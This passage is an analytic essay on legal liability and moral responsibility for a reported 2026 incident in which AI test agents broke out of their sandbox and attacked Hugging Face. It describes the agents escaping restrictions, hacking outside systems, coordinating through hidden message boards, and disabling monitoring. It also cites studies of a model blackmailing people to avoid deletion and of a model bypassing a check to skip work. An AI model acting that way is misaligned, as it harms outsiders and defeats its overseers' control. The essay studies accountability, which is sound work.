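The kind of harm was partly foreseeable. Staff had seen agents break rules inside OpenAI and reach the internet, but the published record does not show that anyone responsible for the July tests had seen them break into another company. Still, an agent that could hack, tended to escape its restrictions and had not solved its task was an obvious danger to anyone who might hold the answer.

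OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". This is not an admission of negligence, because OpenAI was negligent only if a reasonable company would have responded earlier without hindsight.

### The decision to resume

OpenAI responded to the compromise on 5 and 6 July. It removed the login that agents had been sharing, restricted the requests they could make to Artifactory, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant. On 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents built a new board by writing messages into folder names. By the next night, one of them had exploited Artifactory again to reach the internet.

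American lawyers often judge a decision like this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the harm it would avoid. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a two-week pause would have cost OpenAI $1 million and a break-in would do $20 million of damage. If the pause would certainly have prevented the break-in, it was worth taking as long as the chance of one was above 5%. The figures are invented, but two days after finding an administrator-level compromise, a careful engineer might well have put the chance higher than that.

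OpenAI could also have taken an easier precaution. After the incident, it ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on some of the agents' records and found that the system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, which is a good reason to remove anything that makes a model refuse to hack. But a monitor that only alerts a person when an agent leaves the test would not have lowered the models' scores on legitimate attempts.

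### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing, but it is not suing for negligence. It wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total only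 $200,000, but they could be far higher if every misled user counted. The injunction could matter more because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

Proving that the harm was foreseeable may not be enough for the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard. If the same test applies here, it will matter whether the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs or missed them. Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The complaint alleges more cautiously that the company "ignored or missed" the signs, and a company that missed a sign may have been careless but did not know about the danger.

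The state's evidence varies in strength. The state points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but a general warning about what AI might do is much weaker evidence than an alert from the company's own test environment. The figure of 80 incidents is also hard to use without dates. An escape that OpenAI discovered in a September review doesn't show that the company could have foreseen harm in July, unless it should have found the escape sooner.

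The introduction to the California Attorney General's complaint stresses OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report helps the state more on this point, because it describes what responders had found on 5 July, before the attack began.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

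That answer could hurt OpenAI if other labs had identified the problem before July, because harm of this kind would then have been known across the industry. Showing that the labs all ran tests in the same way would not help much. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, Judge Hand held that a whole industry can be careless. If the other labs found the problem only after July, by checking their own records in response to the break-in, Pusateri's point fits better with the claim that the attack was a surprise.

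### What was new about the attack

The best argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the break-in is that hundreds of agents worked together. OpenAI describes it as the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Developers were used to a single agent cheating on its own task. In this case, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. A credential that one agent found became available to all the others. A safety team that had carefully worked out what one agent could do might have badly underestimated what 700 could do together.

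OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their own goals. By this account, the company knew about some of these conditions but had no reason to expect the result. It could also argue that its repairs of 5 and 6 July fixed the flaws it was aware of, and that the agents then escaped through one that nobody knew about.

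But OpenAI itself calls cheating for reward a long-standing problem. It was already studying the problem a decade ago, and its staff had seen the messages by late May. The unknown flaw is also a weak excuse, because the test was meant to measure how well models find and exploit flaws in software. A company running such a test should expect a strong model to find flaws in the software around it too.

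Nguyen and colleagues go further and deny that these were unforeseeable escapes. They describe a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of the model still running. Only the first 42 days, up to the decision to resume testing, bear on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The remaining three weeks matter more for how well it responded.

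OpenAI could rely on *Doughty* in court and argue that an attack by a collective differs from one agent's cheating as much as a chemical eruption differs from a splash. The Edinburgh case looks closer on the published evidence. The number of agents and their route were surprising, but the harm was unauthorised access to computers, which the agents had gained before.

### Hindsight

Anyone who reads the table of warnings already knows that the harm occurred. Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect of this kind of knowledge in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and 24% said it should. They gave another group the same facts, added that the flood had happened, and asked whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. In that group, 57% said yes.

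Hindsight also changes which facts people collect. A list of three warnings leaves out the alerts from the same weeks that came to nothing. Nobody has published how often OpenAI's security staff saw network scans. The alert of 27 June should have stood out if they saw two a year, but it would have been much easier to dismiss if they saw 50 a week, mostly from harmless experiments.

Investigators could reduce the problem by giving the file as it stood on 7 July to engineers who do not know what happened next, and asking them whether they would restart the tests. Engineers who had never heard of the break-in would be hard to find, but changing the names and dates in the file might disguise it well enough. The discovery of 5 July would probably still look alarming, because the evidence was clear enough for OpenAI's staff to recognise a serious compromise and shut the service down.

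### Strict liability

Under some rules, a defendant must pay however careful it was, so the last step of the unforeseeable-error argument does not apply. In many American states, for example, a company that demolishes buildings with explosives must pay if flying debris breaks a neighbour's window, even if it took every precaution. The justification is that the company chose to run the risk and profits from it, so it should pay for the damage instead of the neighbour.

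Even under strict liability, foreseeability can limit what a defendant must pay for. A demolition company is liable for the kind of harm that makes explosives dangerous, but not necessarily for every strange consequence of a blast. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), solvent from an English tannery seeped into a borehole that supplied drinking water. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable, even under a strict rule for escaping substances, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened.

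Nobody knows whether American courts would apply strict liability to tests of hacking agents, as they do to explosives. One factor they consider is whether reasonable care can remove the danger. OpenAI would therefore be making the case for strict liability if it argued that no amount of care could have contained its agents. If it argued instead that ordinary precautions make such tests safe, a claimant would ask why it had not taken them.

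Under product liability, the more familiar route, the seller of a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes. Several claimants have relied on this rule in suits over chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which the National Law Review cites as part of a wider group of cases, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue strict liability and negligence claims over her son's suicide. The state of Florida also pleads strict liability in its suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

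In many states, a claimant alleging a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The National Law Review suggests that AI developers may also argue that nobody can trace a particular output to a specific piece of programming, which makes the faulty design choice hard to identify. This argument is stronger for a chatbot's choice of words than for an agent's break-in, where a claimant could point to an open network connection or a missing monitor without explaining why the model acted as it did.

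Product liability does not fit the Hugging Face case well in any event, because the prototype that did most of the damage was never for sale and Hugging Face had not bought what harmed it.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred one version of the defence. Under AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta making the same point when he announced his suit: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

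The law is narrower than that remark suggests, because a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. OpenAI could not escape liability by arguing that its agents, rather than the company, had attacked Hugging Face, but it could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to do so.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies on AB 316 in the suit it filed over the break-in in September. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). But the computer crime law it accuses OpenAI of violating covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission or cause someone else to. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it is not evidence that anyone at the company knew what the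 agents were doing.

The group also has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. It alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A judge who finds no such injury could dismiss the case without considering foreseeability. The group's founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action.

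### Europe's exception for undiscoverable defects

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the manufacturer of a defective product must compensate people it injures even if the manufacturer was not careless. The preamble says that a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Courts can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

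The directive keeps an exception for development risks. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is much harder to prove than that the manufacturer itself did not expect the defect, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone. The standard applies to the whole period when the product was under the manufacturer's control, which for software may continue long after the sale. Member states can also remove the exception in some circumstances.

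The exception depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and testing can reveal a fault even when nobody understands its cause. An AI developer might argue that nobody yet understands why models behave as they do, but if enough test runs would have shown an agent attacking outsiders, the developer would struggle to prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes property and data used solely for work. If an agent wiped a customer's home computer, the customer would have a much better claim.

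### Benavides v. Tesla

Juries often make the final decision about what a company should have expected. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

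Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's control of the speed. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

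The dispute over foresight concerned drivers' behavior as much as Tesla's software. Tesla only needed to foresee that some drivers would stop watching the road, not that McGee would drop his phone. The safety board later described the same automation complacency in the Uber crash. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash the year before, the board had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers stop drivers from using such systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. By 2019, Tesla would have had difficulty calling this kind of accident a surprise.

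The verdict shows that a jury can hold both the driver and the company responsible, whereas in the Tempe case the courts punished only the driver. It does not settle the law, because juries do not publish their reasons and two California juries had found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

### When publishing makes the next harm foreseeable

In its 2017 recommendation, the safety board told every carmaker about a danger they might otherwise have claimed not to know about. OpenAI's technical report gives AI developers the same kind of warning. From 26 August 2026, a company that lets agents write to a shared service without monitoring them will have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected the agents to cooperate. In Europe, each published incident also adds to the accessible knowledge, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to use the exception.

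When a company publishes its findings about harm, they can be used against it in court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology drew much of its complaint from OpenAI's report and the one by METR and Redwood Research. California's complaint also uses OpenAI's later disclosures, including its October admission that agents had disabled monitoring, as Boone reports. Both complaints strengthen the case for the usual legal advice to publish less.

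That advice is only partly sound. OpenAI's logs, alerts and staff messages already show what the company knew, and a court can order it to hand them over. Publishing therefore does little to make the next incident more foreseeable to OpenAI, but it does make the company's knowledge much easier to prove. Silence has legal risks too, since the California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of incidents and answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted documents.

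For rivals, a published report can create a duty to act on a danger they had not known about. They learn from the report without facing the lawsuits that the company that published it faces. This is a good argument for requiring every developer to report, because no company would then be at a disadvantage for being more open than the others.

Under American law, claimants generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, since otherwise companies might hesitate to fix things. Courts often do not extend this protection to a report explaining what went wrong. A legislature could bar claimants from using a prompt and complete incident report to prove fault for the incident it describes, much as federal law keeps the safety board's reports out of damages suits. Claimants in a suit over a later incident could still use the report to prove that the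 company, or a rival, had been warned. In exchange, victims of the original incident would need a right to see the underlying logs, because the report might otherwise have been their best evidence.

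## Responsibility gaps and the description of agents as rogue

California law stops a company from arguing in court that its AI acted alone, but that doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. Some philosophers think that when certain machines cause harm, nobody does, because no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. They call this a responsibility gap. The two writers who did most to spread the idea meant it as a warning, although a company in trouble might welcome it.

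### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary objects. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases blame follows control. His argument about learning machines runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over it.
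2. A machine that keeps learning while it works acts on patterns that its maker did not write and often cannot read.
3. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
4. Nobody can supervise it closely if it works too fast or has better information than the person watching.
5. Neither the maker nor the operator then has enough control, so blaming them would be unjust.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias did not expect people to give up such machines, since simpler ones could not do the same work.

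Matthias's argument depends largely on how much control its first premise requires. He knew that a manufacturer can often say how frequently a machine will go wrong, but he dismissed such figures because they do not rule out any particular error. Negligence law requires less, since a manufacturer that cannot predict that its robot will gallop can still expect it to bump into children. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a company might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without proper warnings. Even if his argument shows that nobody is to blame for the galloping, somebody may still be to blame for selling a robot that could gallop into a child.

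The second premise also only partly fits today's AI agents. Developers usually stop changing a language model before releasing it, so they can test the same model many times. But nobody can predict everything a model will do by inspecting it. What an agent reads while working, including messages from other agents, can also lead it to act in new ways.

### A war crime with nobody to try

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has identified the surrender, and it bombs them because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, not because it has malfunctioned. Sparrow considers three candidates for trial.

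- **The programmers.** They are to blame if they were negligent. Otherwise, they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose wrongly, and a weapon that learns will make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
- **The commanding officer.** An artillery officer accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning works for a weapon that is merely unreliable. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, a court would be punishing the officer for a decision he did not control.
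- **The machine.** Punishment has to make the offender suffer, and Sparrow doubts that a machine could ever suffer in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative.

He then adds the premise that fighting a war justly requires that somebody can answer for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". Accidents sometimes make this impossible, but he argues that no army should use a weapon that typically leaves nobody answerable.

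Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but are not fully responsible for the choice. The comparison also suggests a reply to him, since most people would severely blame a commander who sent children into battle, partly because he knew he could not control them. Sparrow could respond that this is blame for using child soldiers, and that nobody has yet answered for the particular killing. That leaves a gap only if the victims are owed an answer for the killing itself, as well as for the decision that made it likely.

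Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that the problem returns when that person relies on a machine's judgment. His example is a pilot whose software marks aircraft as friend or foe. If the leaked accounts of the Minab strike are right, the officers involved were in a similar position.

### Careful people and careless ones

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea that technology creates responsibility gaps, so he disagrees with both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when exactly a gap would appear, but does not go as far as Tigard.

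Königs imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to work out what might go wrong. She cannot predict or control what it does, and it injures bystanders. She is still to blame, because she took no care. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when everybody involved was careful. But if careful people use an ordinary machine and it hurts someone, we call that an accident and blame nobody. Königs challenges believers in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

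They could answer by comparing the machine with the person it replaces. A taxi driver who carelessly passes a stopped school bus is to blame. If a driverless taxi does the same after its maker has tested it thoroughly, perhaps nobody is to blame. Königs discusses such a definition and objects that the result depends on which human we imagine in the machine's place. That is a serious problem for unusual tasks, but less so for driving, where courts have long experience judging what a careful person would do.

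Responsibility gaps may therefore exist, but the best-documented cases do not appear to be examples of them. People at Uber had decided to remove the second employee from its test cars, and people at OpenAI had decided to restart its tests two days after finding a serious compromise. Others can judge whether they took enough care. The Kabul drone team has a better claim to be blameless, but no autonomous machine chose their target.

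Königs also separates blame from what he calls moral liability, a duty to compensate someone for damage. A delivery robot company may owe the injured cyclist money even if nobody at the company did anything wrong. Some responsibility gaps appear to exist only because outsiders lack information. For example, somebody approved switching off Volvo's emergency braking, but the public does not know who it was.

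### Four gaps and their remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsibility" covers several things, each of which AI can weaken separately. The examples in the last column are not from the paper.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can weaken it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing | Many people contribute, and each has an excuse | Officers at Minab who may have trusted an old database entry |
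| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | People rely on systems they cannot explain | OpenAI's tentative account of why GPT-4o became so flattering |
| Public accountability | Officials explaining their decisions to the public | Power moves to technical staff and contractors | Central Command's inability to say whether AI had supported a fatal strike |
| Active responsibility | Noticing a duty to prevent harm and acting on it | Engineers and managers think only of technical benefits | OpenAI staff who did not pass on early warnings |

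Each gap needs a different remedy. Better records would help Central Command explain a strike, but they would not make a manager act on an alarm. Under strict liability, a victim could receive compensation without learning why she was hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the expectation that one technical or legal tool will fix everything "solutionism", and they criticise Matthias and Sparrow as "fatalists" for treating the problem as new and intractable. They also point out that individuals in large bureaucracies can escape blame even when no AI is involved.

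Their own proposal is "meaningful human control", which means designing the machine and the organisation around it to respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities. The aim is sensible, but they leave most of the detail to later work.

People can also take responsibility without having been at fault. A mother may apologise and pay for a window her son broke, even though she supervised him properly. Similarly, an AI developer could promise in advance to explain, apologise for and pay for any harm its agents do to outsiders. That would be one way to avoid the "post-responsibility era" that Kiener's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* asks about. The promise would have to be binding, because otherwise the company could keep it only when that was easy. The promise also could not make anyone guilty, so it would not satisfy people who want to see a wrongdoer punished.

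### The moral crumple zone

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the "moral crumple zone" as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

A responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame, can lead to a crumple zone, in which somebody gets more blame than she deserves. This can happen because people who want someone to blame may settle for whoever was closest. If an army made Sparrow's officer answer for everything an autonomous weapon did, it would be creating a crumple zone on purpose.

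A person in a moral crumple zone may still be partly at fault. Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, pleaded guilty, so she was blamed too much only if she also took blame that belonged to the people who designed her job. Useful questions are whether the operator had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm, and who decided how much of each the operator had.

### The case against "rogue" and "misaligned"

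Blame for a company's decisions can shift to the machine as well as to its operator. In November 2026 Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues argued that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned" presents management decisions as a machine's misconduct. Their report, which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published, proposes the term "AI model hazards" instead. By this they mean conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards, for which a company can be held to account.

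Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model has no independent intentions and that its outputs result from people's decisions. OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits and had deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work, and Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. They also object to how investigators frame the problem. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the break-in, and Nguyen and colleagues say that much of the public language about these inquiries treats the agents as rogue. They warn that an inquiry that begins with the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it".

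Some of the facts they cite do not concern the agents' motives. OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July but did not shut down the research models until 23 July. It later fired three researchers who, by their account, had raised alarms about its internal processes. The August investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered the agents' reasoning but not OpenAI's safeguards, which also supports their worry about framing.

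"Rogue" is the harder of the two words to defend, because it suggests that the agent had broken away from its owner. Even if it had, that would be a weak excuse. Employers generally have to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues point out that employers generally cannot avoid liability by blaming the employee's own decisions. An employer has a better defence if the employee was acting purely for private ends, but OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on a test that OpenAI had given them.

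"Misaligned" means that a model pursued aims or methods its developer did not intend, so it describes a failure by the developer as well as a property of the model. OpenAI used the word in a report in August and still admitted there that it had not run its usual monitoring. "Hazard" names a danger but not who created it, and "contributing factors" can do the same in an accident report. A sentence such as "OpenAI restarted the test, and its agents attacked Hugging Face" is more informative than any of these labels.

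### The case for studying the model

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* defends model forensics, its term for the study of why a model took a harmful action. Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make a program run faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will probably get around the filter. A review of management decisions would find the same missing safeguard in both cases and would not show which remedy would work.

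The paper calls a harmful action a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent. It lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a less alarming explanation. In 86% of runs of one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when the researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

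In another such inquiry, researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some software and save the change. Errors already in the software made the check fail, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing them all. It did so less often when the researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggested that it was avoiding work rather than misunderstanding the task. They then let the model choose how thoroughly a reviewer would examine the result. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking the shortcut, so they found no sign of a cover-up. They concluded that the behaviour was "real laziness" and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but acknowledged that their tests might have missed something.

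What a model has learned can therefore cause harm. If two developers left the same hole in a sandbox, only the one whose model had learned to look for holes would have an escape. Repairing the hole does not remove the tendency, which is why OpenAI's agents could build a new message board soon after the company's repairs in July. Customers who lack the developer's safeguards also receive a model with the same tendency. Investigators who treated the break-in as an ordinary security failure would have little reason to request the training records that METR wanted.

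Both accounts can be true of the same incident. The 737 MAX investigators explained how the software pushed the nose down, and their explanation did not excuse Boeing for letting it rely on one sensor. AI companies likewise train their own models, so if investigators find that a model had learned to attack outsiders for a higher score, they should then ask what the company rewarded in training and whether anyone checked the result.

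Even if a model had no bad intent, its developer may still be at fault. An agent that deletes a customer's files because it misread an instruction does as much damage as one that deletes them deliberately, and the company may have been careless to release it.

The two sides disagree about where to begin. An inquiry with limited time should probably start with management, because investigators already know how to read alerts, messages and approvals. Advocates of model forensics concede that current methods are probably insufficient, and that it may not always be right to describe a model as having human-like motives. They also must be able to reproduce the incident. But a company should not use the model again, or assume that its successor is safe, until somebody has tried to find out what its training produced.

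### Who people blame in experiments

If Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues are right about language, making a machine sound more independent should reduce the blame on people. Carro and Lagnado tested part of this in five online experiments with British and American adults (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 2026). Participants read about an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied who had decided what.

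| What the story described | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack banks | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI sought power and chose hacking by itself | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the average gap between the two ratings divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

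Blame for the user fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, but the story had also changed what the user did, since asking for money is not a crime. The last two rows are a better test of the "rogue" description. When the AI had already chosen to hack, giving it an ambition for power made almost no difference to how much anyone was blamed. In another experiment, with 160 recruits, the AI asked a person for money and the person chose hacking. Participants gave the person about 94 points of blame and the AI about 26, so they did not blame machines simply for being machines.

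The fourth experiment, again with 160 recruits, added the AI's developer to the story. When participants read that the developer had skipped security tests, they rated it about as much a cause of the theft as the AI. Including the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. This suggests that people can see a machine as an agent and still hold its maker responsible. However, participants knew exactly what the developer had done wrong, which the public rarely learns in the first days after an incident.

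Average blame for the user also fell, from 49.7 to 28.2, when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. An incident report that lists many components might reduce the blame on people in the same way, though participants in this experiment did not rate a company.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that autonomy mattered much less. Participants held autonomous agents more responsible than supervised ones, but autonomy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, while the type of agent (human, robot or AI) accounted for about 35%. People wanted to punish machines but doubted that it would work, which is close to the difficulty Sparrow raised.

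The evidence on wording is weaker. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", but this is a prediction, not a measurement. Carro and Lagnado cite research by Joo (2024) in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. None of their own experiments tested the disputed question directly by comparing "rogue" with another word while keeping the facts the same.

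Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied what happens to the blame people place on a machine when the law does not recognise that blame. They had 199 American participants act as mock jurors in two invented cases each. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some of the fault to the AI itself in at least one. One of them assigned an AI 65% of the fault for deleting a business's data and did not separately blame the company behind it, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Jurors who saw AI systems as more human-like were only slightly more likely to assign them fault, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 that could both be due to chance.

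The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had each assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company running the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways. The last column shows what a victim who had lost $100,000 could recover if a court deducted only her own share.

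| Juror | Victim | Company | User | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 of the answers the researchers analysed. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. That count includes people like the second juror, who only scaled up the remaining shares. Without them, the count falls to 26 of 95 answers (27%). The study had no group that simply answered twice, so some of the movement may have come from jurors reconsidering their first answers.

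Nguyen, Xu and colleagues suggest making careless companies and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect everything she is owed from either. That would help if the jury blamed a user who had no money, but it would not help the third juror's victim, because the court would still deduct her 25% first. To protect her, the law would have to add the AI's share to the company's before the jury divided up the rest.
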